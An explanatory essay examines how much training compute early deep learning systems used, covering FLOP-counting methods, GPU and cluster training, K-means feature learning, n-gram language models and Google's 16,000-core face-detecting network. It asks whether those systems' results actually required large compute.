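# The compute used by early deep learning systems, and whether early gains needed it

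## Learning features without labels, and how training compute is counted

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, learns a task from examples. Training such a network takes a great deal of arithmetic. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) described a face detector trained on 16,000 processor cores, and other researchers soon got related results with far fewer machines. This raised the question of how much arithmetic a new capability requires. The answer depends on what the networks were learning and on what one counts as compute.

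### Networks, labels and features

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

A popular choice of f is max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. For an image, the inputs to the first layer are pixel values. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review for *Nature*, compare the weights to knobs whose settings determine what the network computes.

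Training sets the knobs. The network processes a small batch of examples, and an objective function measures the error E, the distance between the actual outputs and the desired ones. The training program then works out, for each weight, how much the error would grow if that weight grew slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient. Every weight moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

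w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

where η is the size of the step. Repeating this over many batches is stochastic gradient descent. The slopes come from backpropagation, a procedure that starts at the output and works back to the first layer, applying the chain rule of calculus at each one.

In supervised learning, the desired outputs are labels that people have attached to the examples. Building a face detector this way, as Le and colleagues describe, requires a large collection of images marked as containing faces, often with a box drawn around each face. Unlabelled data has no such marks and is much easier to collect. In *Self-taught Learning* (2007), Raina, Battle and colleagues proposed learning from randomly downloaded images, which need not even show the categories of interest. They pointed out that 100,000 Internet images are far easier to obtain than 100,000 images of elephants and rhinos. Labels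 also carry little information. In *Deep Learning for AI* (2021), Bengio, LeCun and Hinton note that a label that picks one of N categories conveys at most log₂(N) bits. For a thousand categories that is about ten bits, while the image contains a great deal of structure that the label doesn't capture.

An autoencoder is a network that learns from that structure. Its encoder turns the input into a set of internal values, and its decoder is trained to rebuild the input from them. The error is the difference between the input and the reconstruction, so training needs no labels. A network with enough internal units could copy its input and learn nothing useful, so designers add a restriction, such as a penalty that keeps most internal units near zero for any given image (sparsity). The units then tend to respond to patterns that recur across many images.

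Such a unit computes a feature, which is a quantity derived from the raw input that makes a later decision easier. An edge at a certain angle and position is a simple feature, and a face is a far more abstract one. For decades engineers designed features by hand and trained only a simple classifier on top of them. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) called designing features by hand important but labour-intensive, and saw the need for it as a weakness of the learning algorithms.

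A second reason to want features without labels around 2010 was that learning them helped researchers train deep networks. Many researchers had believed since the late 1990s that gradient descent on a network of many layers would get stuck in poor solutions. Around 2006 a group of researchers got around this problem by training one layer to reconstruct the input, then a second layer to reconstruct the activity of the first, and so on. They then added an output layer and adjusted the whole network with whatever labels they had. LeCun and colleagues report that this "pre-training" worked remarkably well for recognizing handwritten digits and detecting pedestrians, especially when labels were few. In 2011 networks pre-trained this way also won a public contest in transferring what a system had learned on some tasks to others.

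The hope was reasonable, but part of the case for it did not last. By 2015 the same three researchers judged that pre-training was needed only for small data sets, because better activation functions had made it possible to train deep networks directly from labels. In 2021 they still thought pre-training had an important effect on how well networks generalise, especially in language, where unlabelled text is plentiful.

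### Two ways to count training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures hardware speed rather than total compute. A core-hour is one processor core occupied for one hour, and a GPU-hour is the same for one graphics card (GPU), a chip that performs many operations in parallel. Both include time the chip spends waiting, so estimating FLOPs from them requires the hardware's peak FLOP/s and its utilisation, the share of that peak that goes into useful arithmetic.

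Some sources use the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or roughly 10^20 FLOP. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) quotes the unit's inventors comparing it to the kilowatt-hour.

The first way to estimate training compute is to count operations from the design of the network. Every connection between two units requires one multiplication and one addition when the network processes an example, so the forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per connection. The backward pass has two jobs at each layer. It computes the slope for every weight, and it computes the error signal to hand down to the layer below. Each job costs about as much as the forward pass, which brings the total to three times 2, or 6 FLOP. If each weight serves exactly one connection, then

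training compute ≈ 6 × weights × examples × passes over the data

This is a heuristic. For instance, the lowest layer has no layer below it to receive an error signal, so its backward pass takes less compute. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI systems, still finds the heuristic a reasonable approximation in practice.

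The second way starts from the machines:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

The first three factors are often public, but the fourth, the share of the hardware's peak speed actually used, is usually a guess. In its 2018 analysis *AI and Compute*, OpenAI assumed 33 per cent for graphics cards and 17 per cent for ordinary processors, based on its own experience. Epoch AI measured between 30 and 75 per cent for image networks on single cards. The figure stays below 100 partly because chips often finish their calculations faster than memory can supply new numbers. When many chips share a job, they must also exchange results over slower links, and some work does not divide evenly, which leaves part of the hardware idle.

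A chip can also spend time on redundant work. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a guide to compute accounting, explains that *model FLOPs utilisation* counts only the operations the model requires, whereas *hardware FLOPs utilisation* counts every operation the chip executes, including redundant ones. Model FLOPs utilisation is the relevant measure for asking how much compute a method needed.

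OpenAI applied both methods to AlexNet, the image classifier that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. To count operations, it multiplied 1.2 million images by 90 passes over them, 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs per image, 2 operations per pair, and a factor of 3 to cover the forward and backward passes through the network. This gave about 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, although the rounded factors it published multiply to nearer 4.9 × 10^17. The hardware estimate assumed two graphics cards, each with a peak of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s, running for five and a half days at 33 per cent of that peak, which gives 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP. Where Epoch AI could make both estimates for a model, they differed by no more than a factor of 1.7.

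All the systems for which OpenAI published both calculations ran on graphics cards, mostly a handful of them, and for such runs a third of peak performance is a reasonable guess. The agreement between the two methods is reassuring for runs of that kind, but it is weak evidence for a large cluster of ordinary processors joined by an ordinary network, where the methods can give very different results.

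Suppose a laboratory trains a network of 10 million weights, each used once per image, on 1 million images, and goes through the set ten times. The operation count is 6 × 10^7 × 10^6 × 10 = 6 × 10^14 FLOP. The run takes 42 hours on 100 processor cores, each with a peak of 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. At full speed, those cores could have performed 3 × 10^17 operations. An outsider who knows only the hardware and the duration, and assumes a utilisation of 20 per cent, will report 6 × 10^16 FLOP, which is a hundred times too many. The error comes from the assumed utilisation. The cores ran at 0.2 per cent of peak, perhaps because they spent nearly all of the 42 hours waiting for weights to arrive from other machines.

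A single graphics card from 2012 would take about 19 minutes to do the same 6 × 10^14 operations, assuming it ran at a third of the peak speed that Epoch AI gives as typical for that year. Moving from 100 cores to one card would look like an enormous saving, even though the learning method had not changed. For this reason Epoch AI prefers the operation count wherever a paper gives enough detail, according to *Estimation*, the documentation of its database.

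The rule of 6 FLOP per weight fails for convolutional networks, the standard design for images from 2012 onwards. These networks apply one small set of weights, called a filter, at many positions in the picture, because a pattern that appears in one corner could appear anywhere. Each shared weight is therefore used in many multiplications per image.

The first layer of DQN, an early network that learned to play video games, shows how far the number of weights can understate compute. By OpenAI's figures, the layer has 16 filters, each 8 by 8 pixels across three input channels, which makes 3,072 weights. The network applies the filters at 20 × 20 = 400 positions, which makes 1.23 million connections. A rule of 6 FLOP per weight predicts about 18,000 FLOP per training example, but the true figure, at 6 FLOP per connection, is about 7.4 million. If every position had its own weights, the layer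 would have 1.23 million weights and use the same amount of compute. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to compute when comparing a convolutional network with one that doesn't share weights, such as Le and colleagues' network, but the number of connections works for both.

### Three meanings of "necessary"

Someone who claims that a result needed a large amount of compute may mean that no method could have produced it with less. This is a claim about the task itself, and it is the easiest to refute, because it is false if any method, even one found later, gets the same result on the same test with less compute.

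The claim may instead be that no method known at the time could have achieved the result with less compute. A replication that used far less compute within a year or so, with techniques already published, would count heavily against this claim, but one that came ten years later and relied on ideas nobody had when the original work appeared would not count against it at all. A decline in the compute required therefore doesn't settle the claim, because it doesn't show which techniques were known at the time.

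The claim may instead be that researchers could not have found the method without many compute-intensive experiments, even if the method itself needed little compute. The relevant quantity is then discovery compute, all the compute used in experiments before the method worked, and it is mostly unknown. Epoch AI recommends leaving these trial runs out of the training total, partly because papers seldom report them.

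Neural Architecture Search used a program to train 12,800 candidate networks and find a good design. Because these trials were the method, they are on record. By OpenAI's factors, a single candidate needed about 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP, less than AlexNet took, and the whole search needed 1.9 × 10^21. Anyone who already knew the winning design could have skipped almost all of that compute. Human researchers also try and discard designs, though usually far fewer, and they rarely report the compute this takes.

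OpenAI itself wrote that massive compute is "certainly not a requirement" for important results, and listed several that had used little. One was the 2013 variational autoencoder, a descendant of the autoencoder that can also generate new examples. OpenAI estimated that training it took under 5 × 10^14 FLOP. This is good evidence that the final training run for an influential idea can use very little compute, but it doesn't show how many runs came before or whose machines they used.

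In all three versions, what counts as "large" depends on the year. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems and found that it doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. (OpenAI had put the later doubling time at 3.4 months, from a smaller sample chosen partly because the systems "used a lot of compute for their time".) At the six-month rate, a run a hundred times larger than its contemporaries becomes ordinary in a little over three years. AlexNet's training took 5 × 10^17 FLOP, some 2,500 times the level that the older trend had reached by 2010. By July 2025 the European Commission presumed a model to be "general-purpose" only above 10^23 FLOP, and to carry systemic risk above 10^25, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines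 for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The lower threshold is 200,000 times AlexNet's training compute.

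## What small machines and large clusters achieved before 2011

Before 2011, researchers who trained neural networks to learn features mostly used desktop computers, and few of their networks had more than a few million weights. Google already ran single training jobs on hundreds of machines, but those jobs involved counting words rather than training neural networks.

### Training one layer at a time

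Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published an influential version of layer-by-layer pre-training in 2006. Their deep belief network is a stack of simpler networks called restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs). An RBM has a layer of visible units x, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units h, and a weight connects every visible unit to every hidden one. Each unit is either on or off, and chance decides which. Given an input, hidden unit j turns on with probability

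P(hⱼ = 1 | x) = sigmoid(bⱼ + Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ)

where bⱼ is a constant belonging to that unit and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The same weights also work in the opposite direction, so the hidden units can produce a reconstruction of the input.

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, set out how training works. The program sets the visible units to a real example and samples the hidden units. From these it samples a reconstruction, and from the reconstruction it samples the hidden units again. Every weight then changes by

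Δwᵢⱼ = η(⟨xᵢhⱼ⟩data − ⟨xᵢhⱼ⟩sample)

The angle brackets stand for an average over a batch of examples. A weight grows if its two units are on together more often with real data than with reconstructions, and shrinks if they are on together less often. On average, it stops changing once the two rates are equal.

Each higher RBM in the stack then learns from the hidden activity of the one below. The procedure is "greedy" because each layer learns to model its own input without regard to later layers.

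This training takes little arithmetic for a network of the size then in use. Each example requires three passes through the weights and two sets of products for the averages, or about 10 FLOP per weight. Raina and colleagues estimated that the 2006 network, which modelled images of digits, had 1.6 million weights. Training it on a million examples would take about 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP. The three other published networks in their comparison had between 2.6 and 3.8 million weights. Raina and colleagues warned that the comparison was rough and that the researchers who built these networks might have been able to train larger ones. But they attributed the small sizes partly to training time, which could reach weeks for a large model on an ordinary processor.

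### Graphics cards

Raina and colleagues moved this training to a single Nvidia GeForce GTX 280, a desktop graphics card with 240 small cores and 1 gigabyte of memory. The main obstacle was the slow transfer of data between the computer's memory and the card's. They therefore kept all the weights on the card throughout training and sent the examples over in large blocks. Their timings for a million examples, with one RBM at a time, were:

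| Weights (millions) | Dual-core processor | Graphics card | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 497 s | 39 s | 12.9 |
| 4.2 | 2,987 s | 184 s | 16.2 |
| 36.9 | 93,586 s | 1,376 s | 68.0 |
| 45.1 | 125,381 s | 1,726 s | 72.6 |

Training the largest of these RBMs on ten million examples would have taken two weeks on the processor and about five hours on the graphics card. The amount of computation is the same on both, about 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP.

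Much of the paper's headline speed-up of about 70 times came from the processor's poor performance on large models. Between the 4.2-million-weight model and the largest one, the card's time per weight fell by about an eighth, while the processor's nearly quadrupled. On the smaller models, which were closer to what other researchers were training, the card was 13 to 16 times faster.

The largest network they described had 96 million weights in four layers above an input of 25,600 values. Each group of hidden units sees only one patch of the image and has its own weights for that patch. This requires many small calculations instead of a few big ones, which suits a graphics card less well, and the measured speed-up for networks of this type was about tenfold. This still cut training from several weeks to around a day. Epoch AI estimates that the work used 10^15 FLOP of training compute, less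 than 1/400 of AlexNet's.

A desktop machine could therefore train a network more than 20 times the size of those in the earlier papers. Raina and colleagues measured running times but not accuracy, so they did not establish whether the extra weights improved recognition.

In *Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets for Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Dan Cireşan and colleagues reported a record error rate of 0.35 per cent, or 35 mistakes in 10,000 test images, on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. They used a plain network in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, without convolution or pre-training. They trained it with labels and ordinary backpropagation for several days on a graphics card, repeatedly distorting the labelled images to get more training data. The learning method dated from the 1980s, so the result supports the view that some old methods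 had lacked only speed and data. Handwritten digits are an easy case, however, because the images are tiny and can be slightly distorted without changing which digit they show.

### A simple learner with many features

Photographs were harder, but a method even simpler than Cireşan's did well on them. In *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, a 2010 workshop paper formally published in 2011, Coates, Lee and Ng compared several ways of learning a single layer of features. They kept the rest of the system the same to measure how much the choice of learner mattered.

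The system cuts random patches out of unlabelled images, evens out the brightness and contrast of each patch, and passes the patches to a learning algorithm, which produces K features. To classify an image, the system computes all K features at regularly spaced positions in the image, adds up each feature's values within each quarter, and gives the resulting 4K numbers to a simple classifier trained with labels.

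The learners included a sparse autoencoder, a sparse RBM and K-means clustering. K-means sorts the patches into K groups. It assigns every patch to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats. Coates and colleagues tried two ways of turning the centres into features. The "hard" version gives the nearest centre a 1 and all others a 0. The "soft" version (they call it "triangle") uses

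fₖ(x) = max(0, μ − zₖ)

where zₖ is the distance from the patch to centre k and μ is the average distance to all the centres. Any centre closer than average gets a positive value that grows with its closeness, and the rest get zero.

They also tested mixtures of Gaussians, a more elaborate kind of clustering, but left them out of the final comparison because training was too slow beyond 800 features. The other learners each used 1,600 features, from patches 6 pixels wide at every position in the image. The test images came from CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten categories, and NORB, which contains photographs of toys.

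| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | NORB accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| K-means, soft | 77.9% | 97.0% |
| K-means, hard | 68.6% | 96.9% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 73.4% | 96.9% |
| Sparse RBM | 72.4% | 96.2% |
| K-means, soft, 4,000 features | 79.6% | not tested |
| Best earlier result listed | 78.9% | 95.0% |

On NORB, the choice of learner made little difference. On CIFAR-10, soft K-means beat the autoencoder by 4.5 percentage points with the same number of features. It also beat several three-layer networks, the best of which had reached 71.0 per cent accuracy.

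The other settings mattered about as much as the choice of learner. Accuracy generally rose for every learner as the number of features went from 100 to 1,600. Spacing the patches two pixels apart instead of one lowered accuracy by at least three points, and a spacing of four lowered it by at least five. A sparse RBM with a spacing of two pixels did no better than hard K-means, about the crudest learner available, with a spacing of one.

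Whitening, which removes the correlations between pixels in the patches, was essential for clustering. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and K-means cannot account for this. With whitened patches, its centres became sharp, localised edges, much like the features that the autoencoder and the RBM learned. For those two, the benefit of whitening was less clear, and for the RBM it faded as the number of features grew.

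The results are evidence both for and against the importance of compute. With 1,600 features, K-means was a point behind the best earlier system on CIFAR-10, and it set the record only when Coates and colleagues raised the number to 4,000. Dense spacing also takes more compute, because a 32-by-32 image has 729 positions for a 6-pixel patch at a spacing of one pixel and only 196 at a spacing of two. Coates and colleagues argued that a fast algorithm can win because researchers can give it more features, even if a more complex algorithm would extract slightly better features when limited to the same number.

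But K-means was already ahead of the other learners with the same number of features, so extra features don't explain that lead. The largest gain in the comparison, 9.3 points, came from switching from hard to soft K-means, which took only a few extra operations per feature. Going from 1,600 features to 4,000 multiplied the work by two and a half and added 1.7 points. Part of the lead over the autoencoder may also come from the soft formula, since Coates and colleagues tried two formulas for K-means and only one for the autoencoder.

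The "large" system also used very little compute by later standards. A colour patch 6 pixels wide contains 108 numbers. Comparing the patches at 729 positions with 4,000 centres takes about 6.3 × 10^8 FLOP per image, or 3 × 10^13 for the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. Training AlexNet took roughly 15,000 times as much. Learning the centres adds less than 10^12 FLOP for each pass over a million patches.

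K-means also reduced the compute needed to find good settings, because it has nothing to tune beyond design choices such as patch size. The autoencoder and the RBM each have several settings, such as the strength of the sparsity penalty, and finding good values means training the model many times. Coates and colleagues repeated this search for each patch size but not for each number of features, which would have taken too much compute.

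### Counting words on 1,500 processors

Raina and colleagues supported their case for bigger neural networks with an example from language processing, where simple models sometimes beat complex ones because researchers could train them on far more text. One of the works they cited was *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* by Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), a Google paper whose models contained no neural networks.

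Given a French sentence f, a translation program of that period looked for the English sentence e that maximized P(e) × P(f | e). P(f | e) measures how well the two sentences correspond, and estimating it requires existing translations. P(e) measures how likely e is as an English sentence. It comes from a language model, which can be trained on English text alone, and such text is as easy to collect as unlabelled images.

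Brants and colleagues built their language models from n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. The model estimates the probability of a word from how often it followed the preceding words in the training text:

P(word | preceding words) ≈ count(preceding words + word) / count(preceding words)

In a patent application on the same work, Brants and colleagues illustrate the counting with three short texts on three machines: "a rose", "is a rose" and "a rose is a rose". Each machine lists the words and word sequences in its own text, and other machines add up the lists. The totals are four for "a", four for "rose" and two for "is". "Rose" follows "a" all four times, so its estimated probability after "a" is 1. "Is" follows "rose" one time in four, which gives 0.25.

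Many reasonable sequences never occur even in a huge text, so their estimated probability would be zero. The standard remedy, Kneser-Ney smoothing, takes a little probability from every sequence that did occur and gives it to those that did not. This works well but requires several rounds of processing. Brants and colleagues introduced a rule that needs less computation, called Stupid Backoff. If a sequence is missing, the program drops its first word, looks up the shorter sequence and multiplies the result by a fixed penalty, for instance 0.4. "Is rose" never occurs in the example, so "rose" after "is" gets 0.4 × 4/10 = 0.16. The scores for the three possible words after "is" add up to 1.24, so they aren't true probabilities, but a translation program can still use them to rank sentences. Stupid Backoff approached the quality of Kneser-Ney smoothing as the amount of text grew. The largest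 models used up to 2 trillion words and punctuation marks and held up to 300 billion n-grams.

Epoch AI lists two of these models among the systems it records as using the most processors. It gives 400 processors and 7.7 × 10^17 FLOP for the Kneser-Ney model, and 1,500 processors and 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP for the Stupid Backoff model. The Stupid Backoff total is three times that of AlexNet, which came five years later.

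These totals were probably calculated by multiplying the number of machines by the running time and an assumed speed, not by counting the operations performed. The Kneser-Ney model, built from 31 billion words, took 400 machines two days, so its total of 7.7 × 10^17 FLOP implies about 1.1 × 10^10 operations per second on each machine. At that rate, 1,500 machines would reach the other total, 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP, in almost exactly a day.

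If the program records sequences of one to five words at every position in 2 trillion words of text, it makes 10^13 entries, each requiring one addition. Dividing the counts adds at most 3 × 10^11 operations. Even with fifty comparisons per entry for sorting, the total is about 5 × 10^14 operations, most of them on whole numbers rather than floating-point numbers. The listed figure is nearly 3,000 times higher. Reading the text, sorting it and sending it between machines probably took up most of the day.

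Large clusters were used for machine learning well before 2011, but the 2007 models are poor evidence that anyone was doing more arithmetic than AlexNet later needed. Those models suited a cluster because counts can be added in any order, so each machine could process its share of the text alone. Neural networks were much harder to divide among machines. As Raina and colleagues pointed out, each update to the weights depends on earlier updates, so machines working on separate examples must keep exchanging results.

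## Google's 16,000-core network, 2011 to 2012

In 2011 a group at Google X, the company's laboratory for long-term projects, began training neural networks on clusters as large as those Google already used for counting words. The group's best-known result is the face detector that Le and colleagues trained on 16,000 processor cores. The training ran on DistBelief, the group's own software for splitting one neural network across many machines. In *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, Dean, Corrado and colleagues describe DistBelief and explain that they did not use MapReduce, Google's existing tool for processing data in parallel, because it was ill-suited to the repeated weight updates of training.

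Most earlier networks that learned from unlabelled images had learned to detect only edges and other simple shapes. Le and colleagues conjectured that slow training was partly responsible. To finish in a practical amount of time, researchers had reduced the size of their models and data sets, and these reductions kept the networks from learning anything as abstract as a face. The Google network was an attempt to train without these reductions.

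### The network and what it minimised

The training set contained 10 million colour images of 200 by 200 pixels, each a frame from a different YouTube video. Faces were not especially common. When the group ran a standard face detector on 100,000 small patches from these images, it marked fewer than 3 per cent as faces.

Each image passes through three stages of the same design, with three layers each, nine in all. In the filtering layer, each unit computes a weighted sum of the values in a patch of 18 by 18 pixels. Eight units with different weights cover each patch, so the layer produces eight "maps" of filter outputs. In the pooling layer, each unit squares the outputs in a 5 by 5 block of one map, adds them up and takes the square root. Its value changes little when a pattern shifts slightly within the block. The last layer, local contrast normalisation, subtracts the local average from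 each value and divides the result by the local spread, which evens out differences between bright and dim parts of an image.

Unlike a convolutional network, this one doesn't share weights between positions. A filter in the top left corner and a filter in the middle learn separately, each from its own patch of the image. Weight sharing builds in tolerance only to shifts in position, and the group wanted the units to learn to tolerate other changes too.

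Separate weights also make the network very large. If the filters are one pixel apart, the first stage has 183 × 183 positions with 8 filters each, and each filter has 18 × 18 × 3 weights, which makes 260 million weights. The second and third stages receive eight maps instead of three colour channels, and have about 518 million and 367 million weights. The total of 1.14 billion is close to the 1.15 billion parameters that Le's slides give for the network in his talk *Tera-scale deep learning*. The network was 12 times larger than the 96-million-weight network that Raina and colleagues had described in 2009, although Le described it in the slides as 100 times larger than any previously reported.

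Each stage is an autoencoder. Training adjusts its weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

Σᵢ [ ‖W₂W₁ᵀxᵢ − xᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀxᵢ)²) ]

Here xᵢ is the i-th input to the stage, W₁ contains the filter weights, and W₂ contains the decoder weights. The first term is therefore the reconstruction error.

In the second term, (W₁ᵀxᵢ)² is the vector of filter outputs, each squared, and Hⱼ adds up the squares in pooling unit j's block. Each square root is the output of one pooling unit, apart from ε, a small constant that keeps the slope finite near zero. The factor λ, which the group set to 0.1, weights this term against the reconstruction error.

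The second term makes the pooling units sparse. Suppose the squared filter outputs in two blocks add up to 2. If each block has half, the penalty is √1 + √1 = 2. If one block has all of it, the penalty is √2, or about 1.4. Training therefore favours filters whose response to any one image is concentrated in a few blocks. The penalty doesn't depend on how the response is divided within a block, so filters that react to similar patterns tend to end up in the same block. Le's example is two filters that detect the same edge in slightly different places. One image produces the outputs 1 and 0, another produces 0 and 1, and the pooled value is 1 both times.

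All three stages were trained at the same time, on the sum of their objectives, whereas the 2006 pre-training methods trained one layer at a time.

### Five copies on 1,000 machines

At four bytes each, 1.15 billion weights take up 4.6 gigabytes, not counting the decoder or the gradients. Dean and colleagues point out that graphics cards of the time typically had less than 6 gigabytes of memory and sped up training only a little when a model did not fit in that memory.

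The group therefore divided the network by image region. One copy ran on 169 machines with 16 cores each, and every machine held the units and weights for its own part of the image. A machine sends a unit's value to another machine only if a unit there is connected to it, and DistBelief sends that value once even if several units need it. Connecting each unit only to a local patch reduces this traffic, whereas in a fully connected network every machine needs results from all the others.

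The cores of each machine formed three groups, only one of which did arithmetic. Of the other two, one read data and the other sent or wrote it (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2012, appendix).

Five copies of the network ran in parallel on 845 of the 1,000 machines, each training on a different fifth of the images. The copies shared one set of weights, which parameter servers stored in 256 portions. In each training step, a copy fetched the current weights, computed the gradient on a batch of 100 images and sent it to the servers. The servers then updated the weights without waiting for the other four copies.

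A gradient is usually slightly out of date when it arrives, because other copies of the model have changed the weights in the meantime. Different portions of the weights may also have gone through different numbers of updates. Dean and colleagues concede that there is little theory showing that training this way is safe for neural networks, but they found it worked remarkably well. If a machine breaks down, only its own copy of the model stops.

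In their own experiments they made the procedure more stable with Adagrad, a rule that gives every weight its own step size:

ηᵢ = γ / √(sum of the squares of all gradients so far for weight i)

A weight whose gradients have been large changes in smaller steps from then on. A single copy of the model also trained for a while before the others started.

Speed rose much more slowly than the number of machines. An image network with 1.7 billion weights ran just over 12 times faster on 81 machines than on one, mainly because many machines had to wait for the slowest. A fully connected speech network with 42 million weights ran 2.2 times faster on 8 machines than on one, but adding more machines slowed it down.

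The speech network assigned a short piece of sound to one of 8,192 acoustic states, and its training set contained 1.1 billion examples. Dean and colleagues compared how long several methods took to train it. The fastest used Adagrad with 200 copies of the network. The second fastest computed the gradient over very large batches, using 2,000 copies and a coordinator that gave small portions of work to whichever copy was free. The team reported that a cluster could reach the same accuracy as a graphics card in less than a tenth of the time.

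The cluster trained the network faster than a single graphics card did, but the card trained an identical network, so the task did not require a cluster. Dean and colleagues wanted the shortest training time "regardless of resource requirements", and the cluster was faster because it used hundreds or thousands of cores.

### Faces, bodies and cats

Le and colleagues assembled 37,000 test images, 13,026 of which showed faces, to check whether any unit had become a face detector. They classified an image as a face when a unit's output exceeded a threshold, tried 20 thresholds per unit and recorded the best accuracy. They also built test sets for human bodies and cat faces with the same proportion of positive images.

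| Detector | Faces | Bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit before training | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best unit in the first layer | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Best linear filter | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best unit, no contrast normalisation | 78.5% | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Best unit | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |

The "linear filter" involves no training. The group cut 100,000 random patches out of the training images, measured how similar each patch was to every test image, and kept the patch that best separated faces from other images. The face unit beat this filter by 7.7 points, and the body and cat units beat their own linear filters by 8.6 and 7.0 points.

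The group also removed the images with faces from the training set and retrained the network. The best unit then reached only 72.5 per cent on faces, slightly below the linear filter. This is good evidence that the original unit had learned from the faces in the videos and was not a general-purpose shape detector that happened to suit the test.

The network was trained without face labels, but the group needed labelled images to find the face unit and its threshold. By the dimensions above, the top stage has about 130,000 pooling units, and the best of so many will score above chance by luck. This selection explains a small part of the result, since the best unit in the untrained network, picked in the same way, scored 67.0 per cent, 2.2 points above always answering "no". The trained network's face unit was a poor practical face detector, wrong on more than one image in six.

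The slides also plot the face unit's response to altered pictures of faces. The group shifted the pictures by up to 20 pixels, resized them to between 0.4 and 1.6 times their original size, and used faces turned up to 90 degrees away from the camera. The unit still responded after fairly large changes of all three kinds. The group then searched numerically for the image that maximised the unit's output and found a blurry face. The same search on the cat unit produced the blurry cat that made the project famous.

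### ImageNet with 22,000 categories

The group then used the network for supervised classification on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They started from weights learned from unlabelled YouTube and ImageNet images and added one classifier per category on top. They trained the classifiers on labelled images, then trained the whole network on them. As a control, they trained the same network from random weights, using only labelled images.

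| | 10,000 categories | 22,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| Google network, labels only | 16.1% | 13.6% |
| Google network, unsupervised learning first | 19.2% | 15.8% |

The headline improvement of 70 per cent was a rise in accuracy from 9.3 to 15.8 per cent on 22,000 categories. Training a large network with labels alone produced 4.3 points of that 6.5-point gain, or about two thirds, and unsupervised learning added the other 2.2. With 10,000 categories, the network fell short of the earlier record when it was trained with labels alone, and beat it only when the unsupervised stage was added.

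The comparison with earlier work is approximate, since researchers had split the images into training and test sets differently. It also can't isolate the effect of compute, because the earlier systems used other methods, with hand-designed features.

### Other methods with the same machines

Le and colleagues compared their network with two familiar methods, K-means clustering and ordinary deep autoencoders.

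| Method | Faces | Bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google network | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |
| Deep autoencoder, 3 layers | 72.3% | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| Deep autoencoder, 6 layers | 70.9% | 69.8% | 68.3% |
| K-means, 30,000 centres | 72.5% | 69.3% | 68.5% |

These models "also used 1,000 machines for three days", according to the last appendix of the paper's longer version. Popular accounts of the experiment usually leave this out. It was easy to miss because the separate appendix that Le and colleagues published with the conference paper ends one section earlier.

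In this control, the other methods ran on as many machines for as long, but scored about nine points lower on faces. None of them matched the best of 100,000 patches copied from the training images. A large amount of machine time was therefore not enough to produce a good face detector. The difference came from the design of the filtering, pooling and normalisation, or from the objective used with it.

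The K-means control has weaknesses. To save computation, the group shrank the images for K-means to 40 by 40 pixels, a twenty-fifth of the original pixel count. It's hard to tell how much of the gap comes from this, although a face that fills the picture is still recognisable at that size. The group also seems to have clustered whole images, whereas the K-means system that set a record on CIFAR-10 used small, closely spaced patches. Coates and colleagues later stacked several layers of K-means and got face-selective units using 30 machines.

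Equal machine time can also involve different amounts of arithmetic. A 40-by-40 colour image contains 4,800 numbers, and comparing it with 30,000 centres takes about 2.9 × 10^8 FLOP. For 10 million images, that is 2.9 × 10^15 FLOP per pass, around a twentieth of what the Google network needed. On full-size images, K-means would have needed about 7 × 10^16 FLOP per pass, slightly more than the network. K-means could have made many more passes through the data in its three days, but they would probably have helped little, because the centres barely move after a while.

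The deep autoencoders are a fairer comparison in one respect, because they too used local patches. But they used sigmoid units, which are hard to train in deep networks, and the six-layer version did worse than the three-layer one on faces and bodies. The group tuned the settings of all these models as well as its resources allowed, but researchers rarely put as much effort into a baseline as into their own method.

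These results barely test the conjecture that high-level features need a large network and a lot of data. The controls show only that machine time and data do not guarantee such features. Testing the conjecture would require a much smaller version of the same network, or the same network trained on far fewer images.

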